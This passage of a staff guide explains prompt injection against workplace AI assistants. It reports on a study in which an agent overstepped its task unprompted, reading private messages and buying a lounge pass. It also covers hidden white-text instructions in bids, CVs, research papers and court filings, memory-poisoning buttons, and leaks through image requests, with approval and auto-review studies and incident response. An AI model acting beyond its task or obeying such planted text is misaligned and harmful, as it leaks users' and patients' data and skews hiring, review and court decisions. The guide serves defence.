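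A search for suspicious phrases that finds nothing does not show that a document is safe, because attackers can reword their instructions to avoid it, as they can with the filters David C warns about. Khodayari and Acharya searched the web for known phrases, and most of the instructions they confirmed followed a few dozen templates, as expected from such a search. The EchoLeak email did not mention AI, so a search for phrases about AI would have missed it. A match deserves attention, although in an article about AI security it will probably be a quotation.

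The last advice, to open files only from known senders, comes from phishing training, where it works fairly well. It helps a little here by keeping out material from strangers. But the email Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted rating from the spam filter, so it would have looked like an email from a known sender. A real colleague can also forward a file without knowing what is in it. And if the assistant searches the mailbox, it can read messages the user sensibly left unopened.

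UC Today's *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs* improves on this advice by recommending that staff treat every document from outside as untrusted before using it with Copilot, including documents from partners and those supplied during procurement. It also recommends teaching staff that opening a document and asking an AI assistant to act on it carry different risks. For example, Ines may safely read a bid that she shouldn't give to an agent with access to the purchasing system.

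### Where official and provider guidance agrees, and what it asks of staff

The government agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic all recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, defining the task clearly, and having a person approve actions with serious consequences. None of them expects the model's own resistance to prompt injection to be enough. In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on a product's built-in safeguards. Google's Gavish warns of attacks that need no direct input from the user, which supports Anthropic's caution about scheduled tasks.

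Guidance differs on what people should use agents for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They add that simplifying or abolishing a tedious, repetitive process might be better than handing it to an agent. Anthropic advertises Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the logins that staff already have. On the product's safety page, however, it strongly advises against using it to handle contracts or access work accounts with sensitive company data.

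A vendor portal normally shows contract prices, so an employee who followed the safety page could not use the agent for much of the work the announcement describes. Anthropic's very good test results for the product may justify more confidence than the safety page expresses, but an individual purchasing analyst is in no position to decide that. Her employer should decide which sites and accounts the agent may use, and enforce the decision with the list of allowed sites that Anthropic offers administrators.

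Anthropic also asks users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it isn't fair to expect this of "regular non-programmer users". On its current page, Anthropic gives more specific advice, telling users to look out for Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they asked. Ines could notice those things if she were watching, but she uses an agent so that she can do something else. In an attack like EchoLeak, she wouldn't have seen any of these signs even if she had been watching.

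According to the same page, users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. That would be a poor basis for disciplining an employee who used the settings her employer gave her, though it may settle who is responsible between Anthropic and its customers.

Tom's Guide tells readers not to summarise anything they don't trust, which is even less practical. A recruiter who followed this advice could not use an assistant to summarise CVs.

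The agencies' guidance is for organisations that develop, sell or run agents. Most of its recommendations, such as giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, are far beyond an ordinary user, so sending it to all staff would achieve very little. Protections that work by default or with a single switch, such as Microsoft Edge's list of sites and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, are closer to what an office needs. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode isn't intended for everyone, but a team that handles confidential bids all day is a good candidate.

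### Comparing three suppliers

Ines has to compare three bids for infusion pumps. Each supplier has sent a PDF of about 40 pages, and she also wants delivery and warranty terms from their websites.

With the default setup, which adds no time, she goes back to the conversation she used that morning, which still contains the department's budget. Her connectors and memory are on, and her browser agent is logged in to the purchasing system. She attaches all three PDFs and asks the agent to check the websites and "get the best one moving".

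Suppose the second PDF contains an injected instruction. The agent has all three suppliers' prices in its context and could send them to an outside web address. It could also rate the other two bids lower, save a note recommending the second supplier, or place an order. Her vague request makes an order look like part of the task.

The safer setup takes about 20 minutes longer. The times below are rough estimates for somebody who already knows where the settings are.

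| Step | Minutes added | What it prevents |
|---|---:|---|
| Turn off connectors, web search and memory in the approved assistant | 2 | Access to her email and the shared drive; a lasting note |
| Give each PDF its own new conversation, and ask for the same eight facts with page numbers | 6 | One supplier's text changing a rival's entries or leaking a rival's price |
| Send an agent to each website in a separate, logged-out session | 5 | Orders, payment changes and leaks from the purchasing system |
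| Type the facts into a spreadsheet and rank the bids there | 7 | Suppliers' wording influencing the ranking directly |

This setup follows the privilege rule closely. Each supplier knows its own bid and has no right to see the others, and the assistant reading that bid can't see the others either. If an injected instruction made the assistant send out everything in its context, the attacker would get one supplier's bid and Ines's eight questions. That could still matter if the attacker were a competitor who had tampered with the file, but the other two bids would be safe.

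The second supplier could still make its own entry look better, for instance by getting the assistant to report a five-year warranty when the contract offers two. Ines can use the page numbers to check the entry against the contract.

On a busy day she could take only the first step and put all three PDFs into one new conversation. That takes two minutes and protects her email, the shared drive and the purchasing system. One bid could still distort the entries for the others, and their prices could leak if the product loads images from the web. She might accept those risks for a small stationery order, but probably not for pumps that the hospitals will use for ten years.

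The IT department could also save her the two minutes by setting up a workspace for bids with connectors, web search and memory already turned off.

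## Checking the assistant's work and responding to signs of manipulation

Even with the safer setup, Ines has to check the entries for the pump bids against the suppliers' documents. Checking may also help her discover an attack that the settings didn't stop.

### What a user can notice

Some attacks leave signs in the answer. It may include something unrelated to the question, such as praise for a glove manufacturer when Ines asked which deliveries are late. It may contain an unexpected link, a request to log in again, as in the ChatGPhish demonstration, or pressure to act today. It may also include a recommendation with no reason given, or with a reason she can't find in the documents.

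An agent can also do things nobody asked for, such as drafting a message to a stranger or sharing a file. Anthropic tells people who use Claude in their browser to stop the task immediately if Claude turns to unrelated topics, visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information.

Most odd results have an ordinary explanation, such as a misread question or an invoice that really is urgent. It helps to ask who would gain from the error. If the assistant gets the delivery dates wrong in all three bids, it has probably just made a mistake. If it gets only one bidder's warranty wrong, in that bidder's favour, that may also be a mistake, but Ines should check that bidder's PDF more carefully.

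Asking the assistant whether someone has manipulated it is a weak test, because the injected instruction is still in the context and can influence the reply. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that no manipulation occurred, but an admission is useful, as when Claude and Codex both mentioned the hidden sixth problem in Howard's quiz.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) documents thousands of successful attacks on agents, many of which left no trace in the final answer. A normal-looking answer is not evidence of safety. Staff should learn the signs of manipulation, because they reveal some attacks, but shouldn't wait for a sign before checking. How much they check should depend on how they will use the answer.

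### Checks in proportion to the stakes

Nobody will check every summary, and an assistant that needed it would save no time. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the user is doing | What to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a report is worth reading | Nothing, unless something looks odd | None |
| Repeating a fact in an email or report | The passage in the source, with the sentences around it | A minute or two per fact |
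| Deciding about money, a contract or a person | Every fact the decision depends on, and anything important that the answer left out | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Letting an agent act in another system | Sent mail, sharing settings, orders and the activity log | 5 minutes |

To check a fact, the user should open the original document, because even a quotation in the assistant's answer could be wrong. Asking the assistant for page numbers makes this much quicker.

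To find what an answer has left out, the user has to pick a few important things from the original and look for them in the answer, because checking the facts it includes can't reveal what is missing. Ines might choose the clause on price rises and the penalty for late delivery. With an inbox summary, she can compare the number of messages it covers with the number that arrived.

Some claims need to be checked against a source outside the document. If an email gives a supplier's new bank details, the assistant's summary may match the email perfectly even if the email is fraudulent. Ines should phone the supplier on the number in the contract to check the details.

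Staff should not log in through a link or QR code in the assistant's answer. They can type the address or use a bookmark instead, and a real notice will still be there after they log in. This takes about 20 seconds and stops a false login notice from working, however convincing it looks.

The best place to check what an agent has done is the system where it acted. The sent mail folder shows which messages went out. A drive's sharing settings show who can open each file, and the user should look for outsiders and for links that anyone can open. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that a manipulated office agent could send messages as the user and schedule itself to run again, so the list of scheduled tasks is also worth checking.

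Many agents also keep an activity log of the pages they opened, the files they read and the tools they used. Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Users who try to read a whole log will probably give up, but they can still scan it for outside addresses and for files unrelated to the task. An agent that can delete email could remove a message from the sent folder, so after a serious incident the IT department should check the mail server's records.

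### Reading an approval request

OpenAI advises users to review the details of an approval request before answering it, and to make sure they are comfortable with any information the agent will share.

Suppose Ines has asked a browser agent to find the delivery terms on three pump suppliers' websites. It asks her to let it submit a contact form on one of them. She should check four things:

- the recipient, meaning the person or company that will receive the form
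- the content, meaning every word in it, since the "message" box might contain a rival's price
- the destination, meaning the actual web address, which may not belong to the supplier whose name is on the page
- the relation to the task, since reading delivery terms doesn't require sending anybody a form.

The last check needs no technical knowledge. An attacker can use a real supplier's name and write politely, but the action they want from the assistant has to benefit the attacker, so it often has little to do with what the user asked for.

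*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a request for approval include a plain-language description of the action, an indication of whether the user can undo it, the agent's reason, and an option to change the details before approving. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should wait. Some products show only the computer command the agent would run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), technical users can judge such a command but other people typically can't. An office worker who doesn't understand a request should refuse it and ask IT.

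Even a careful reader can miss a problem, because the approval request may not include the information needed to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem, in addition to the old one of people ignoring warnings. Ines might let the agent share a folder with a supplier's account manager, as she does every month, without knowing that the agent copied the rival bids into it ten minutes earlier. Before she approves anything that sends or shares files, she should open the folder or attachment herself.

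Refusing a suspicious request may not be enough either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. A user who refuses because something looks wrong should therefore stop the whole task.

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for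 approval, so they do think about some of what it shows them.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The command shown was fake, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

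Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and probably took less care because they had less to lose. They were also programmers reading commands, so the result may not apply to office staff.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people more like Ines. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent described each action in plain language. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The agent overstepped by itself, with no attacker involved.

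One group had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions. They approved actions that went beyond the task in 40% of decisions (96 of 238), and averaged about eight seconds per request. Of the group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. A phone call looks helpful, and an attacker would also try to choose a helpful-looking action.

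In another group, a model screened the actions and sent the doubtful ones to the user for approval. It sent all seven excess actions, and the participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote their own rules in advance. They mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, then approved 67% of the excess actions it asked about. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control evidently doesn't show that someone is catching the actions they should refuse.

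Yan's first group refused 60% of the excess actions, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of the dangerous commands. Plain language may explain part of the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to choose "always allow". That option is reasonable for opening files in a folder set aside for the task, but it is a bad choice for sending, sharing, deleting or paying, because the user gives up the chance to stop actions that an attacker would want.

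### What providers have changed

The main response from providers has been to ask users to approve actions less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes one such change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what its actions can affect. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent now decides whether to allow the action. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have interrupted the user, compared with three under automated review.

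Anthropic's auto mode also replaces most requests with an automated check. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for several plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so office staff on those plans may have it without having chosen it.

Anthropic tried auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown the testers. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so both checks together would have stopped 943. A human check on top of the automated one adds almost no protection, at least when people click through requests as these testers did.

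Both companies were testing their own products, and both warn against relying on them completely. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that attacks in OpenAI's tests sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users may have little or no control over the automated reviewer.

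Dartmouth's staff guidance, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work. That is good advice only if the person will read the requests. Ines can choose manual approval for a ten-minute task and read all four requests, but for a two-hour task with 80 requests, the automated check would probably protect her better, and she should keep sensitive systems out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* also warns that when Claude operates the computer through its screen, the permission checks for its other tools don't apply, so she can't assume that a request will appear.

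People think harder about plans than about single requests, so Ines could start a new conversation and ask the agent for a plan before it opens any outside material. No supplier's text can have influenced that plan, and she can then compare any later request with it.

### What to do when something looks wrong

A user who sees a warning sign doesn't need to work out whether it was an attack. They should take these steps in order.

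1. Stop the agent with its stop button, and make sure it has stopped. Closing the window may not be enough if the agent runs on the provider's computers. Pause any scheduled tasks as well.
2. Keep the conversation and the source file. The original file matters because a printout or screenshot can lose hidden text. Leave a suspicious email where it is. Forwarding it to a colleague puts the injected instruction in another mailbox, where another assistant may read it.
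3. Report it to the security team, preferably by phone.
4. Disconnect the connector that the assistant was using. A password change may not do this, because a connector often holds its own permission to enter the account.
5. Check for messages sent, files shared, new mail rules and saved memories. A mail rule is a standing order to forward, move or delete messages automatically, so a hostile one can keep leaking email long after the conversation ends. Take a screenshot of anything unfamiliar before removing it.
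6. Change any exposed passwords, including any that were in the conversation or in files the assistant read. Go to each site by the usual route.

The order has two exceptions. If the agent won't stop, the user should disconnect it first. If the user has typed a password into a page they reached through the assistant's answer, they should change that password at once and then report the incident.

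Reporting comes before the user's own checks because other people may have received the same email. The security team, unlike the user, can search every mailbox for it. Users who wait until they are certain will often report too late, and people report early only where they don't expect blame.

The security team needs to know the time, the product and account, what the user asked for, and what looked wrong. It also needs to know what was connected to the assistant, and which links the user clicked, requests they approved and passwords they typed. The user should say what they have done since, because their clean-up can look like the attacker's work in the records. The conversation may be the only full account of what happened. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that the agent can process sensitive files with no audit trail and without the organisation seeing it.

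Anthropic also wants users to report suspicious behaviour to it. At work, the security team should make these reports, because the conversation may contain confidential material.

### Who decides on legal notification

If the incident affected personal data, the employer may have to tell a regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)), requires an organisation to do this without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still keep a record of the breach.

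If an injected instruction makes an agent delete or alter staff records, that is a personal data breach even if no data leaks. A leak of three suppliers' prices normally isn't a personal data breach, but the employer may have promised the suppliers confidentiality in a contract.

The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, which means it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may briefly investigate a suspicion before then, but it must begin promptly. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the organisation is doing about them. Investigators rarely know all this within three days, so the law allows the organisation to supply the information in stages.

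The decision belongs to the employer, not to the person who used the assistant. A manager with authority over data protection usually makes it, with facts from the security team and advice from the data protection officer if there is one. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests making sure that the people who decide about breaches can communicate easily with those dealing with the threat. It also recommends assigning someone to record what the organisation does. If the AI provider handles the data on the employer's behalf and discovers the breach, it must tell the employer without undue delay.

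The UK has its own version of the GDPR. The ICO's *Personal data breaches* gives the same 72-hour deadline and says organisations must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a proposal that would extend the EU deadline to 96 hours and focus notification on higher-risk breaches. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that talks can't begin until the Parliament has agreed its own. In mid-November the Parliament still had 1,840 amendments to consider (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler*). The deadline remains 72 hours until the law changes.

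### One Thursday, from 10.00 to 17.30

This incident is invented. Ines has her mailbox and the shared drive connected, and her assistant can't send email.

- **10.00** Ines asks which deliveries are late. The assistant names two, then adds an urgent item saying that the supplier of wound dressings has new bank details and she must confirm them today through a link. She hadn't asked about payments, and this supplier always writes to the accounts department.
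- **10.03** She doesn't click. The assistant has finished its answer, so there is nothing to stop, but she pauses the 7.30 briefing. She leaves the conversation open and types nothing more into it.
- **10.06** She takes a screenshot and searches her mailbox for the supplier's name. The email looks like a routine note about a delivery. She leaves it where it is.
- **10.10** She phones the security team. She says that she isn't sure it is an attack, that she clicked nothing and typed no password, and that the assistant could read her mailbox and the shared drive.
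- **10.20** At the team's request, she disconnects both.
- **10.25** An analyst goes through the checks with her. They find no unexpected messages, shared files or mail rules. The assistant's memory has a new note saying that the supplier's bank details are verified. They take a screenshot and delete it. She has no exposed password to change.
- **11.00** The security team finds the same email in 14 other mailboxes and removes it, keeping a copy. Three of those colleagues have used the assistant that morning, so the analyst starts on their accounts.
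- **11.30** The accounts department phones the supplier on the number in its contract. The supplier hasn't changed banks. Nobody has paid the false account.
- **14.20** The assistant's records show that, while answering Ines at 10.00, it requested an image from an outside address. The address contained text from another email in her mailbox, with the names and home addresses of six patients who receive dressings by post. The leak was over before she had read the answer. The hospital group is now reasonably certain that it has had a personal data breach, which gives it until 14.20 on Sunday to notify the regulator.
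- **15.15** The manager responsible for data protection meets the data protection officer and the analyst. The leaked email reveals something about the patients' health as well as where they live. The manager decides to notify the regulator and tell all six patients.
- **16.40** The data protection officer sends the first notice. It says that the group is still checking three other accounts and will send more information.
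- **17.10** The security team tells Ines what it found and asks her to leave the connectors off until it has spoken to the provider.
- **17.30** Ines has stopped trusting the rest of the 10.00 answer, so she reads the morning's delivery emails herself before going home. Both late deliveries were real.

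## Using AI to assess documents whose authors want a particular result

The false bank details in Ines's inbox came from a criminal. Job applicants, bidders and students are asked to send documents, but they too gain if an AI assistant assesses those documents favourably. So does a researcher whose paper is under review, a company whose product page the assistant compares with others, or the opponent in a lawsuit.

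Most of the settings that protect Ines's mailbox do little here. Even if a recruiter turns off every connector, web search and memory, an injected instruction in a CV can still raise the score, which is all the applicant wanted. No approval request will appear, because the assistant takes no action. Giving each CV its own conversation still helps, as it did with the pump bids. Beyond that, protection depends on how the recruiter prepares the documents, words the request and uses the answers.

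### Hidden prompts in research papers

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some of them now get an AI tool to write the review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported in *'Positive review only'* that 17 papers on arXiv, a public site where researchers post work before formal review, contained hidden prompts asking AI tools for good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

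Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten demanded a positive review. Five told the AI to recommend acceptance, and two of those also demanded praise. The other three gave a detailed outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. A review written to that outline would look balanced, so an editor would have little reason to doubt it.

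The same searches found nothing on four other sites for unreviewed papers. Eighteen is still probably an undercount, because authors can hide text in the copy they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, said the AI commands in a paper they had co-written were inappropriate and planned to withdraw it, according to Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST*. KAIST called such acts unacceptable and promised guidelines on using AI. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the use of such commands. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to AI as research misconduct.

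### Where the jump from 5.34 to 7.99 comes from

In an analysis that first appeared in July 2025, Lin warns that hidden instructions can raise review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The figures come from an experiment by Ye, Pang and colleagues, reported in *Are We There Yet?* (2024). They took papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, added instructions in tiny white letters after the conclusion, and had GPT-4o review them. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

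GPT-4o's reviews had no scores, so the researchers trained another language model on real reviews to estimate the score, from 1 to 10, that each review implied. On that scale, 5.34 is borderline and 7.99 is close to a clear acceptance. Both figures are averages of these estimates, so they don't mean that any conference raised a paper's score by 2.65 points.

Ye, Pang and colleagues got similar results with two other automated review systems, where average scores rose from 3.40 to 6.27 and from 5.82 to 7.26. They also tested three models from other companies, but only for other weaknesses. The rise from 5.34 to 7.99 is therefore good evidence about GPT-4o in one review system, but weak evidence about whatever assistant an office uses today.

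Manipulated reviews can also harm honest authors. In a simulation, replacing 5% of the human reviews with manipulated AI reviews could push 12% of the top papers out of the top 30%.

### Tests on newer models

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. An altered font hid the injected instruction, so software extracted a demand for a positive review where a human reader saw ordinary words, such as a copyright notice. The table covers papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. Each range shows the lowest and highest results across the three conferences.

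| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted the instructions, while two Gemini models from about the same time mostly did not. The last column makes the stricter models look slightly more resistant than they are, because GPT-5.4 rarely gave a paper an 8 and an instruction had to move its score further to count there. But the gap between the two pairs of models is just as wide in the other column. Some of the small rises may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper.

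In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots themselves and found that ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. According to Search Engine Journal, the team later published a larger study of 42,000 answers, in which instructions to make a review more positive worked more than 98% of the time on both. ChatGPT's results look hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's. The wording of the instructions and the model behind the chatbot could both explain the difference, so a reviewer can't assume that a well-known product is as resistant as the best model in the table.

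The two teams also got different results on where hidden text works best. Torrielli and colleagues found that instructions near the start had more influence, whereas Li and colleagues found that instructions at the end of the paper had the strongest effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Checking only the first or last page is therefore unreliable.

None of this covers the newest models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon. That model did well in PromptArmor's test, but the test was about serious harm such as data leaks, so the result is little help here.

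### Hidden text in CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real CVs. The researchers used software to search 196,682 CVs collected by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for prompt injections. It flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The researchers call this a lower bound because the software may have missed some, but manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false positives, which would reduce the rate to roughly 0.9%. One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which now uses the detection software in its own products.

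In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text was a list of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advert, with no instruction to the assistant. This is still an attempt to change the verdict with text the recruiter can't see, and the same check will find it. It isn't prompt injection as defined here, because the assistant isn't following an instruction.

As early as 2019, before recruiters commonly used language models, applicants were hiding keywords in their CVs to get past software that searched for particular words. In the older of the study's two collections, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Reports that the practice keeps growing are therefore out of date if they refer to the rate, but the number of such CVs still rose in the newer collection because more people were applying.

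Hidden commands are much rarer than hidden text in general. At the rate in the newer collection, a recruiter with 200 applications would expect about two CVs with hidden text, but only about one in five batches of that size would include a hidden command. Some vacancies attract more. Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026, a Stanford researcher hiring a lab technician found hidden prompts in several CVs, and that some of the prompts told the AI not to mention them.

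General-purpose prompt injection detectors did badly on CVs. Two found only 7% and 5% of the CVs with hidden text, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. A third found 87%, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. Zhang and colleagues did much better by looking for text that software could extract but a reader couldn't see.

Hidden text may not help an applicant much. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each applicant's advantage shrank as more applicants used it, and disappeared when most or all of them did. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, hidden self-promotion improves an applicant's ranking when few applicants use it and the candidates are of similar quality. Candidates near the cut-off for an interview are often of similar quality, so recruiters should check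 those applications most carefully.

### White text in a court filing

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion with instructions scattered through it in white three-point text. The instructions were for any AI model reading the motion to agree with it. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes this as apparently the first confirmed attempt of its kind on an American court.

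404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a man who hid instructions for AI in a Connecticut court filing. The court noticed because the document had more white space than his other filings. The article reports that Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so there was no AI for the text to influence. The judge warned him and set a hearing. On the morning of the hearing, he filed more hidden text, including a joke and a link to a SpongeBob video.

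The judge let the case continue but ordered the plaintiff to make future filings on paper. The judge wrote that the attempt was improper even though it failed, because the other side must be able to see and answer anything meant to influence a decision. The plaintiff called the text an "audit" of whether the court used AI. That explanation is doubtful because the text contained an instruction to agree with his motion, which would have helped him if it had worked.

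404 Media asked ChatGPT to rule on the motion, and ChatGPT ruled against it. When 404 Media asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed one and ignored it. This was a single test, but it suggests that a lawyer might have to ask to find out that an opponent's filing contains hidden text.

Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a court in Brazil fined two lawyers for white text in a petition. The text told the court's AI tools to review the petition without challenging it. Lawyers who use AI to summarise the other side's filings face the same risk, and a summary that leaves out weak points in an opponent's argument could damage their client's case. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises lawyers to check an opponent's filing for hidden content in its extracted text, text styles, metadata and PDF layers.

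### Pages and buttons that recommend a company

A company can also influence which product an assistant chooses. The glove manufacturer's button did this by saving a note in the memory of Ines's assistant. Microsoft traced the real buttons to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get a company into AI assistants' memories. One button belonged to a security vendor, and some tried to save whole paragraphs of sales copy.

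Other companies put the instruction on the page itself. Khodayari and Acharya found 541 copies of one message on a single website, telling AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. Search Engine Journal's writer, while researching prompt injection, found a security blog that ended its list of references with an instruction to AI systems to always recommend a certain book.

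Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are more useful than the explanation because the user can open them and see who wrote them. If all the praise for a glove comes from its manufacturer, that is useful for Ines to know even if nobody injected a prompt. She can also write down what matters to her hospitals before searching, and ask the assistant for facts about each product instead of a recommendation.

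### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

Some researchers defended their hidden prompts as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many journals and conferences ban reviewers from using AI, and a hidden instruction might expose those who break the rule.

Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that didn't help the author, such as a request to review a different paper. The prompts Lin found all helped the author, and they also made bad traps because a glowing review doesn't prove that an AI wrote it. Lin doesn't assume that every author meant to cheat, because the near-identical wording suggests that some copied others without much thought.

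ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rejected the excuse in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). It compared the authors to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. In the same statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

The next year ICML set such a trap itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy of no AI use, which all of them had agreed to. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. An honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both phrases by chance. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every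 flagged review.

Hidden instructions caught 506 ICML reviewers who had used AI against the rules. Their 795 reviews made up about 1% of the total. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for them had broken the rule. The trap catches only careless reviewers, since those who find the instruction or rewrite the AI's text won't be caught.

In ICML's tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The request looked harmless, like the extra problem in Howard's quiz, which may be why so many models followed it.

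NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, used a similar trap in 2026, and it misled at least one reviewer who had not fallen into it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to Word. He rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had put the text there. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online.

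Auer thinks such traps damage trust by treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools. ICML had the better case for its trap because the reviewers had agreed to the rule and a person checked each result. Anyone who finds hidden text in a document could repeat Auer's mistake. A conference, a recruitment website or a file converter may have added the text, so the author deserves a chance to explain.

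Some teachers also hide instructions in assignments, such as a request to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana" in an essay. A student who uses a screen reader might hear the instruction and follow it in good faith, so an odd word in an essay doesn't prove cheating, though it is a reason to talk to the student.

### Working through 200 applications

Suppose Ines's hospital group advertises for a purchasing assistant and gets 200 applications for ten interview places. The recruiter could score them with an AI assistant as follows. The times are rough estimates.

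| Step | Time |
|---|---:|
| Write the criteria and decide what to do about hidden text | 1 h 30 min |
| Extract the full text of every CV and compare it with the visible page | 1 h |
| Read the hidden passages in about 4 flagged CVs, at 10 minutes each | 40 min |
| Have the assistant score each CV in a new conversation, at 1½ minutes each | 5 h |
| Read the top 20 CVs and the next 30, at 6 minutes each | 5 h |
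| Read 10 of the remaining 150, chosen at random | 1 h |
| **Total** | **14 h 10 min** |

The recruiter writes the criteria before seeing any CV. There might be four, each worth up to three points, with a note of what earns each point. One criterion might be experience of ordering supplies.

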